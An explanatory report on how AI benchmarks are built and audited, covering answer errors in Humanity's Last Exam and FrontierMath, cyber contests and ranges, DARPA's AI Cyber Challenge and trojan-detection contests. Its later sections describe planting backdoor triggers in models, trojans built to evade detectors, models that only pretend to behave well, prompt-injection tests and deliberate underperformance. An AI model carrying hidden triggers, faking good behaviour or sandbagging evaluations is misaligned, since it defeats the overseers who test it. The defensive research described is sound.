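If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have wrong official answers. The models fail nearly all of those 50, along with 190 (20%) of the 950 sound questions. About 240 questions pass the filter, and about 21% of them have wrong official answers.

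If w is the share of submitted questions with wrong answers and f is the share of sound questions that the models fail, the share of wrong answers after filtering is

w / ( w + (1 − w)f ).

With w at 5%, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Sound questions the models fail | Wrong answers among the survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |

The filter therefore gets worse as models improve, so anyone who builds a harder successor to HLE the same way will need much better checking.

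On HLE itself, about 19% of the attempts passed. If nearly every question with a wrong answer got through, an error rate of 3% among the attempts would have become 16% among the 13,000 that passed. This estimate is rough because the attempts probably include several versions of the same question, and reviewers later removed some bad questions. Repeated attempts can also add errors, because a contributor who keeps rewriting a question until the models fail may stop at a version that contains a mistake.

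The filter also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% on questions that the organisers selected partly because those models failed them. AlphaFold3 had a similar disadvantage in CASP17. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not have this disadvantage and scored 25.3%, although its developer could have seen the public questions. That is the highest score in the organisers' 2026 article, but it does not show how well the models of late 2026 perform.

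### How wrong answers limit an honest score

If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%. A model's expected score is its true accuracy multiplied by the share of questions whose official answers are right, so two models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 76.5% and 68%. The errors reduce the gap between them from 10 points to 8.5.

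A score well above 85% on such a test would be suspicious. The model could reach it only by giving many of the same wrong answers as the contributors, either because it had memorised them or because it made the same mistakes. (Lucky guesses could add a little, since 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice.)

Errors in the official answers can also make a model look overconfident. Phan and colleagues asked each model how sure it was of its answers and found that models were often very confident and wrong. In some of those cases, the model may have been right and the official answer wrong. But such errors can explain only a small part of the finding, because GPT-4o missed 97% of the questions and no audit has suggested that most of the official answers are wrong.

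### Four attempts to count the errors

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published the first prominent audit of Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse's agent Crow and independent experts checked the official answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. The research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on how one read the question.

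One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that surveys of the Earth's gases don't include it. The models got the question wrong, but it's unclear what knowledge it tested.

The organisers then ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported in a revised version of their paper that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They attributed much of the difference to procedure, because they had used several reviewers for each question and let the contributor reply. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

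They had also audited samples from all subjects. After first auditing 300 questions, they removed or revised questions with common faults, such as answers that depended on rounding. A second sample of 300 had a disagreement rate of 15.4%. The standard error is about 2 points, so the rate for the whole set could be from 11% to 20%.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 30% contradicted by published research |
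| Phan and colleagues, targeted review | A sample in biology, chemistry and health | 18% disputed, or 25% with a single dissenter |
| Phan and colleagues, general audit | 300 from all subjects | 15.4% disputed |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

Phan and colleagues also point out that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, so a reviewer can't find them in the literature. That may explain why the experts disagreed, but it is a weak defence of the questions, because if only the contributor can check an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model's different answer is wrong. The ARC Prize avoids this problem by keeping a puzzle only if at least two people have solved it. HLE's organisers could have asked a second specialist to answer each question without seeing the official answer, though they might not have found one for some questions.

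The fourth audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. It split each question into the problem, the answer and the written solution. Outside experts judged each part, several models each tried the question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts decided whether to accept the question unchanged. Two teams of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty questions that seemed fixable. Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers, because some of the 19 kinds of fault are mistakes in the solution or the formatting.

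Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected set. On questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If scores on the other questions didn't change, these gains imply that roughly a quarter of the questions had such an error, close to FutureHouse's result for its two subjects.

One reason for caution is that Alibaba also develops language models, and models were used to help find the errors. If a reviewer focuses on questions where models' answers differ from the official one, the corrections will tend to raise the models' scores, even if every correction is right. Official answers that are wrong but match the models' answers would remain. Zhai and colleagues had human experts make the final decisions, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

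OpenAI found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which a system has to fix a fault in real software. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is more than 16% of the whole set, even if the other 362 tasks had no such flaws. Unlike HLE, SWE-bench Verified was not built by selecting tasks that models failed. But flawed tasks were still common among those that models often failed, so the flaws mattered more as models solved the other tasks.

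HLE's organisers made some repairs themselves after the release. They invited the public to report errors and checked every report, often with the contributor. Students from leading American universities also worked through a sample of the questions in full. To find questions whose answers a model could look up, the organisers identified those that models answered correctly only with a search tool. They checked these by hand and removed any whose answers were easy to find. They also promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach the limit of the original.

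### FrontierMath's owner was also a participant

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024. OpenAI commissioned the problems, and mathematicians wrote them.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI introduced its model o3 in December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored below 2%. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's support until then. One of Epoch's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians hadn't known about the support, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised.

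Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but couldn't show the questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. It requested this permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI introduced o3. But the agreement never prevented Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

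Besiroglu also wrote, in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such a promise. Even a company that keeps it can run hundreds of versions of a model on the problems and choose the best, which its competitors can't do. Google DeepMind's gift to CASP created a milder conflict, because laboratories around the world held the answers.

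To address this, Epoch was preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. OpenAI couldn't use these problems to score its models unless it paid mathematicians to solve them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on these problems, according to The Decoder.

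Fifty problems can expose a large discrepancy but not a small one. A model with a true accuracy of 25% would have a standard error of about 6 points on them, so it could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37%. If a company's access had raised its model's score by 5 points, the gain would probably go unnoticed.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 11 May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human experts had checked the results, Epoch released a corrected set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these numbers, where Tier 4 is an extra set of especially hard problems:

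| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |

In all, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) had errors. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original set. The highest possible score was probably higher than that, since some errors may not have affected the answer.

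FrontierMath kept its problems secret, which is a sensible precaution against contamination, but this also limited who could find the mistakes. The people who wrote and reviewed the problems had already missed them. Competing companies saw their scores but not the official answers, so they couldn't object the way SV-COMP's participants do. Epoch could have hired more mathematicians, but if each problem took a specialist eight hours, independently solving all 350 once would have taken 2,800 hours. And because OpenAI owned the problems, Epoch would apparently have needed its permission to show them to outside auditors.

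OpenAI was the only outside party with most of the answers. This access made people distrust the test, but it was also one of the few ways an outsider could have corrected it. Like any participant, though, OpenAI had more reason to report errors that lowered its score than errors that raised it.

The models' answers could also have helped find faulty problems. If several independent models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, someone should recheck the problem. This check was almost useless when the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, which may partly explain why Epoch needed a year and a half to discover how many were faulty. HLE had a serious outside audit within six months because anyone could download it. An organiser who wants to keep questions secret should therefore budget for independent experts to solve them before the first test and reserve the right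 to show them to auditors.

### Problems without known answers

Epoch has also started testing models on open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody knew the answers when Epoch chose the problems, so there was no answer key to leak or get wrong. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch links to solutions written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People or AI systems have solved 17 of the problems since the set began. As of 29 October 2026, all these solutions were newer than the training data of every model Epoch had tested.

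A checked proof is much stronger evidence than agreement with an expert's answer, provided the Lean version states the right problem. But if every model fails, the result doesn't show which model came closest, or whether anyone could have solved the problem. Once somebody publishes a solution, the problem is also of little use for testing later models. The approach works for mathematics because a computer can check a proof, but few questions about biology or history have answers that can be checked this way.

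### Paying for whole tests

The Center for AI Safety also ran SafeBench, a contest for complete test sets that measure or help to reduce risks from AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided $250,000. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, SafeBench received nearly 100 entries, and judges considered how clearly each one assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its results were to evaluate. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

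The three first prizes went to very different tests:

- **Cybench** has 40 professional-level tasks from hacking contests.
- **AgentDojo** has 97 tasks and over 600 security tests for agents that read untrusted data, such as a web page with hidden instructions.
- **BackdoorLLM** tests attacks that plant hidden behaviour in a language model.

Winners of the smaller prizes included BioLP-bench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and Poser, which has 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model behaves well consistently and the other only pretends to, and the tester has to tell them apart by examining their internal workings.

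By the time the Center for AI Safety announced the winners in April 2025, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench to test leading models. That is good evidence that the judges chose a useful test, but not that the prize made it useful, because the adoption came first. The announcement lists no such users for the other seven winners.

A prize for a finished test also does little to maintain it. All eight winners published their data, which lets outsiders find errors but exposes the items to contamination. With 40 tasks, Cybench has a standard error of about 8 percentage points for a system that solves half of them. Somebody also has to pay for new tasks once models have solved the old ones. HLE's organisers spent twice as much on prizes and still needed several more rounds of checking.

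AgentBeats is a contest run by Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley RDI's *Announcing* argued that existing tests of AI agents were fragmented and their results hard to reproduce. In the first phase, teams built tests, which the organisers call green agents. In the second, teams built purple agents, which competed on a selection of the best tests from the first phase. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported over 1,300 teams and more than $1 million in rewards. That total includes cloud credits and access to models, so it isn't comparable with SafeBench's cash prizes.

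Berkeley RDI reported in February 2026 that the judges of the first phase included researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, Sierra and Lambda, as well as people who had built well-known tests. Sierra and Lambda also had their own tracks in the contest. Companies that make or use AI agents therefore helped choose the tests, though they are also likely to know which tests would be useful.

The second phase had four short rounds. According to Berkeley RDI, the last round, due on 24 May, used all the tests from the first three and several others, to reward agents that did well across many kinds of task. This design should help expose faulty tests, since teams that lose points because a test's answer is wrong can object, as at SV-COMP. But the organisers had promised in advance to use some of the winners, so a winning test's use in the second phase is weaker evidence of quality than two government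 institutes' decision to use Cybench.

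## Hacking contests and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Cybench takes its tasks from capture-the-flag contests, which began at the hacking convention DEF CON in 1993, according to *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024). In the usual format, an author builds a program or website with a deliberate flaw and hides a secret string, called the flag, behind it. A team scores points by submitting the flag. Nobody has to judge the answer, because the flag is too hard to guess, so a team that has it must normally have exploited the flaw.

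*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes a task in which the system under test receives a copy of a website containing a dummy flag, while the real flag is on a separate server. The system can study the copy freely, but it scores only if it retrieves the real flag from the server.

This check gives no partial credit. In several 2024 runs, a model found half of a flag, submitted it and scored 0. Zhang, Perry and colleagues therefore also split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on these, at 47%, but it solved only 10% of the full tasks, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5%.

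### Reusing old contest tasks

Old contest tasks need repair before anyone can reuse them. Shao and colleagues collected 568 tasks from CSAW, a yearly contest at New York University, and had validated 200 when they published. Many tasks needed outdated software, and some files had gone missing since the contest. Cybench has a solution script for each of its 40 tasks and, unlike Humanity's Last Exam, an automatic check that runs the scripts to confirm that every task is still solvable.

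The two test sets measure difficulty differently. The NYU set uses the contest's points, from 1 to 500, which were set before anyone had tried the tasks. Cybench uses first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took during the contest, and ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First-solve time predicted the models' results well in 2024. Without hints, at least one model solved 73% of the tasks with a first-solve time of up to 11 minutes, and no model solved a task with a longer one.

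First-solve time is the fastest team's time, so it doesn't show how long a typical professional would need. If solving times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 10 hours, the fastest of 20 teams would need 30 minutes on average, and the fastest of 200 only 3 minutes. Real tasks take some minimum time, so the effect is smaller, but the same task will still look easier in a popular contest. The clock also runs while teams work on other tasks, which makes some tasks look harder. Zhang, Perry and colleagues accept that times from different contests are difficult to compare.

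### Write-ups and perfect scores

After a contest, teams and organisers publish write-ups that explain the solutions step by step. Cybench relied on these write-ups to prepare its tasks. They are also a source of contamination, because models may have been trained on them.

Anthropic's Claude 3 may have done better on older contest tasks because it saw them or their solutions in training. Shao and colleagues found that it scored 1,500 points on the tasks from CSAW's 2022 finals, above the human median of 1,321, but zero on those from the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The difference could also be luck. A task is worth at most 500 points, so Claude 3 could have scored 1,500 by solving only three. If it solved exactly three of the 56 tasks from the two years, and all were equally hard, the chance that all three would come from 2022 is about one in eleven.

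Newer models have surpassed those early scores. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it was given on every attempt, according to *Section 3*, a set of published notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had already done the same, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 89%. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure limits, and it no longer considers the test informative enough. The tasks had been public for well over a year, so the models may have remembered some of them, and the scores can't show how much.

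Developers now use other tests. Anthropic's September 2026 summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's cyber results named ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Scores on newer tests can't always be compared between companies. On CyScenarioBench, each company's scores come from different tasks, according to a note in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Planting flaws in real software

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software instead of puzzles. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Of 42 entrants, seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not intervene after deploying their systems, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

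Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the systems' code and the contest's records for *SoK*. Several of these researchers belonged to the winning team, and others worked for the organiser, Kudu Dynamics. These ties gave them unusually good access, but also an interest in presenting the contest favourably.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in projects such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Experts wrote most of them by hand, basing them on past flaws. Restoring old flaws would have been easier, but language models might have seen the fixes in training. Systems had to search a whole project to find 33 of the flaws. The other 30 were in batches of recent changes, which systems had to check as a developer might check new code before accepting it.

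### Checking a finding and a patch

To prove a finding, a system submitted an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, and the organisers ran the program on it. Such an input resembles a violation witness at SV-COMP. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried their input only once discarded a valid finding, even though the organisers ran inputs 100 times by default.

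Checking a patch takes more work. The patched program had to compile, no longer fail on the inputs that had exposed the flaw, and pass the project's own tests. In the 2024 semifinal, a team could get points for a patch only if it had itself proved that the flaw existed, which penalised systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the inputs from all the teams, and they reviewed the patches by hand after the contest.

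Zhang, Park and colleagues showed why the manual review matters by running Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on all 63 flaws, with the proofs supplied. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but experts judged the patches for 20 of those to be wrong. Its success rate was therefore 84% by the automatic checks alone, but 52% after expert review. One faulty patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause.

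The tests in SWE-bench Verified had the opposite fault, since they rejected correct solutions. Reviewing one tool's patches by hand took one person about a week, which an organiser can do for 63 flaws but not for thousands.

### How the points worked

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that proves a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on a warning from another tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| Correctly linking the evidence about one flaw | up to 7, or a loss of up to 7 if wrong |

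The first three kinds of submission earned full points at the start of a challenge and half at the deadline. The organisers then reduced a team's total on each challenge according to its accuracy there. Accuracy of 90% cost almost nothing, 50% cost 6% of the points, and 40% cost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of submissions that were correct.

The penalty for incorrect submissions was mild. Suppose one system makes five submissions on a challenge, all correct and worth 4 points each, for a total of 20. Another makes twelve, of which six are correct. Its 24 points are multiplied by (1 − 0.5⁴), which leaves 22.5, so it wins. At SV-COMP, by contrast, a single missed bug cancels out 16 correct proofs. The milder rule suits a contest meant to encourage new methods, but it does little for a volunteer maintainer who has to read six bad submissions to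 get six good ones.

The penalty still decided second place. Only 32% of the patches from Theori, a security company, were correct, and the penalty took 16.3 points off its score. Theori finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, which it would have beaten without the penalties, and won $1.5 million less in prize money.

After DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016, a competitor claimed to have simulated an entry that did nothing, and concluded that it would have come third under the contest's scoring rule. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) uses the case to warn that reducing security to one number can reward bad practice.

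The AIxCC ranking also reflects how reliably the systems ran. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, but Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark filled their disks. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a low score could mean weak methods or an outage. Someone who used such a contest to evaluate dangerous capabilities could therefore greatly underestimate a system that crashed.

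### What DARPA reported

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The semifinal results come from DARPA (2024), and the final results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The rise between the two rounds wasn't all due to better systems, because the software and flaws were different and the organisers had fixed problems with the contest.

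DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which put the share found at 77%, and later corrected the number to 63. The teams patched 68% of all 63 flaws, or 80% of the 54 they found. The announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared it with bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost per successful submission and gives total spending as $359,000. That implies about 2,400 successful submissions, many of them for the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws found, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. This is a fairer figure to compare with a bounty, though it excludes the teams' two years of work.

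Four of the seven systems became open source on the day of the announcement, and DARPA promised to release the other three, the challenges and the contest's records within weeks. According to the 2026 study, the competition data was still awaiting official release. DARPA and its partner agency also offered $1.4 million for using the systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

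### Planted flaws and natural ones

The organisers know how many flaws they planted, so they can calculate a success rate. The teams found 54 of the 63, or 86%, with a standard error of about 4 points. The teams also found 18 real flaws, but nobody can calculate a rate for those without knowing how many others they missed.

An organiser could use the planted flaws to estimate how many real flaws existed. The systems found 86% of the planted flaws and 18 real ones, so if both kinds were equally easy to find, there were about 21 real flaws. The true number was probably higher, because real flaws in well-tested projects are probably harder to find than planted ones. Ordinary automated testing, without any language model, found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs, many of which the organisers had deliberately made easy to find in order to test patching. A few of the planted flaws were back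 doors labelled with the word "flag", which a system only had to delete.

Nearly two-thirds of the planted flaws were in C and the rest in Java, but 12 of the 18 real flaws were in Java. All 11 patches the teams wrote for real flaws were for Java programs.

Even the number of real flaws is uncertain. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25, of which the teams patched 12, while DARPA counts 18 flaws and 11 patches. DARPA noted in its slides that more information would follow once the maintainers had been told, which may explain the gap. The organisers report real flaws privately and withhold the details until the maintainers have fixed them or the standard 90 days have passed, after which a flaw is of little use as a test item.

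Finding real flaws is better evidence that a system is useful or dangerous outside a contest, but planted flaws are better for comparing systems. Organisers who plant faults in AI models face the same trade-off.

### A network attack in 32 steps

By early 2026 the hardest contest tasks were also losing their value as tests. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks written by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each task tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack may link dozens of steps across many machines.

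AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to control completely, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models score 100% on Cybench, so the older test couldn't show this difference.

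In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. With ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 is only about 1.4 standard errors, so luck could explain it. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

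Small differences in reliability greatly affect how often a model finishes a long chain. If every step were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. *How good is Mythos?* argues along these lines that the first completion didn't imply a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had already come very close. That is fair about the first completion, but an average lead of six steps is still substantial. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes.

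A chain of steps can also hide what a model can do. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial site, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial equipment.

The ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building ranges with active defences.

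### What contest tasks can still show

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Capture-the-flag scores can no longer help much with such a decision, because the leading models solve nearly all the tasks and the tasks have no one defending the targets.

Low scores are still useful, because a model that fails easy tasks despite good tools and a generous budget is unlikely to manage a long attack. This makes contest tasks a quick first check for smaller models and models that anyone can download. The tasks can also show when an ability once limited to the best models becomes widely available. An unexpectedly low score from a strong model is a reason to check for a broken test harness, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. With safeguards switched on, the same tasks can show whether a model refuses plain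 requests, but not whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

Organisers can also limit the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that a model reads and writes. AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. A live contest offers new tasks with no published solutions yet, and if a model competes alongside human teams, the human results come from the same day.

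Testing strong models carries its own risks, so a test harness now has to contain the model as well as keep the answers secret. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

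## Trojan detection contests: test models with planted faults

A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the network will misbehave in some rare situation. A contest for finding hidden behaviour therefore needs models whose faults the organisers already know, so the organisers usually train some models to misbehave. Each test item is a whole model, and the ground truth is the organisers' record of how they trained it.

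The planted fault is often a trojan, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of an attacker who adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, labelled as speed limit signs. A network trained on these pictures can pass every ordinary test and still misread a stop sign with a yellow square.

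### How TrojAI made its models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020, and NIST ran the tests. An agency that buys or downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so participants had to judge finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

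In the early rounds, the organisers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes. To plant a trojan, they added a coloured polygon to some pictures of one sign and labelled them as a different sign. They also put the polygon on other signs and kept those labels correct, so that the network couldn't learn that a polygon always means the second sign. Some later triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, while others changed the colours of the whole picture like a photo filter.

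Trojans are easy to confuse with ordinary faults. A badly trained network also misreads signs, and an attacker can often fool an untampered network with small changes to a picture. The organisers therefore required high accuracy and trained many of the models to resist such changes.

In the first round, participants received 1,000 labelled models for practice. The organisers kept 100 models for the test and another 100 to check whether participants had tuned their detectors to the test. They released fewer practice models over time, because a real buyer rarely has hundreds of similar models with known answers. A language-model round in October 2024 had 11 practice models and 136 test models.

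### A server that tests detectors

Participants uploaded their detectors, and NIST ran them on the hidden models in isolated virtual machines without a network connection. Each detector estimated the probability that a given model contained a trojan. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours.

NIST ran the teams' detectors on government computers rather than sending out the test models, because the programme was meant to produce automatic detectors and people with access to the models might have solved the problem by hand. One drawback was that research software often works only when its author supervises it. Because the code came from outsiders, each team also had to name a contact at its institution.

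The server made the test easier to renew. NIST's *License* allows staff to use submitted detectors when they design later rounds. Kulp-McDowall told participants that, by the time the third round opened, NIST had run the detectors still on file against the new models. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that NIST arranged to publish both hidden sets after the first round.

### Two ways to score a detector

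TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If pᵢ is the probability that a detector gave to the correct answer for model i, its score on n models is

−( ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ ) / n.

Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that.

The organisers later switched to ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with a trojan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An invented example with four models shows how the measures can disagree:

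| Model | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, trojan | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2, trojan | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 3, clean | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 4, clean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| ROC-AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Detector A separates clean models from those with trojans perfectly but gives probabilities that are too low. Detector B ranks a clean model above one with a trojan, yet it has the better cross-entropy. Under the old measure, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. They also avoided extreme answers, because giving a clean model a 99.9% chance of having a trojan adds 6.9 to the sum.

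ROC-AUC measures how well a detector tells the groups apart, but a buyer also has to decide which score should raise an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, A would miss both trojans. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common trojans are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If half the models have trojans, as in the contest, about 95% of its alarms are correct, but if one model in a thousand has a trojan, fewer than 2% are.

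### The NeurIPS challenges of 2022 and 2023

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest in 2022 that also asked participants to plant trojans. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, compare the winners with the strongest existing methods they tried:

| Task | Measure | Existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a trojan | ROC-AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
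| Name the label it produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Mark the trigger's position and shape | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Plant trojans that evade detectors | Highest ROC-AUC of the detectors (lower is better) | 0.739 | 0.493 |
| Detect evasive trojans in the final round | ROC-AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

Overlap is the area that the predicted and real triggers share, divided by the total area they cover. The winning detectors could detect that a network had a trojan, and usually identify what the trojan did, much better than they could locate the trigger.

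The final round showed that trojans that evade existing detectors can still be caught by other detectors. In the earlier round, the organisers' own detectors had done little better than guessing on trojans made by the team NJUST, with a ROC-AUC of at most 0.526. For the final round, the organisers used NJUST's method to train 1,000 networks, half of them with trojans, and two teams perfectly separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones. The networks were small and only read handwritten digits, so the result doesn't show that detectors would do as well on larger models.

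In 2023 the contest moved to language models. In one task, participants had to find the triggers for thousands of trojans in a single model (NeurIPS, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*). In the other, they tried to draw harmful behaviour from a model trained to avoid it, and the organisers ranked the ten best teams by manual evaluation (Mazeika, 2023, *TDC 2023 Update*).

A participant who came seventh of 16 on the larger model explains in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* that teams had to find the exact triggers used in training. Other text could produce the same behaviour but did not count as correct. This rule gives the contest clear correct answers, but a defender needs to know about every input that causes the behaviour, planted or not.

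### What TrojAI's organisers concluded

The TrojAI teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it gets much worse on large models. Trigger inversion searches for the input that sets off the trojan. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two.

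Repeated testing led to little overfitting to the hidden test set. The organisers reran detectors from the fourth round, which often did better on the practice models than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the second hidden set. Detectors did much worse on models from other rounds. One team's third-round entry did well on that round's models and poorly on those from the second and fourth, though some teams' later entries worked on more rounds. Testing on a second hidden set built the same way as the first can't reveal this weakness. NIST warned that leaderboard scores apply only to the specific models tested.

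Most detectors also flagged some of the same clean models as trojaned. A network trained on images that nearly always show cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. The organisers call these faults natural vulnerabilities. They found patches that fooled clean image networks, but the patches generally worked less reliably than planted triggers.

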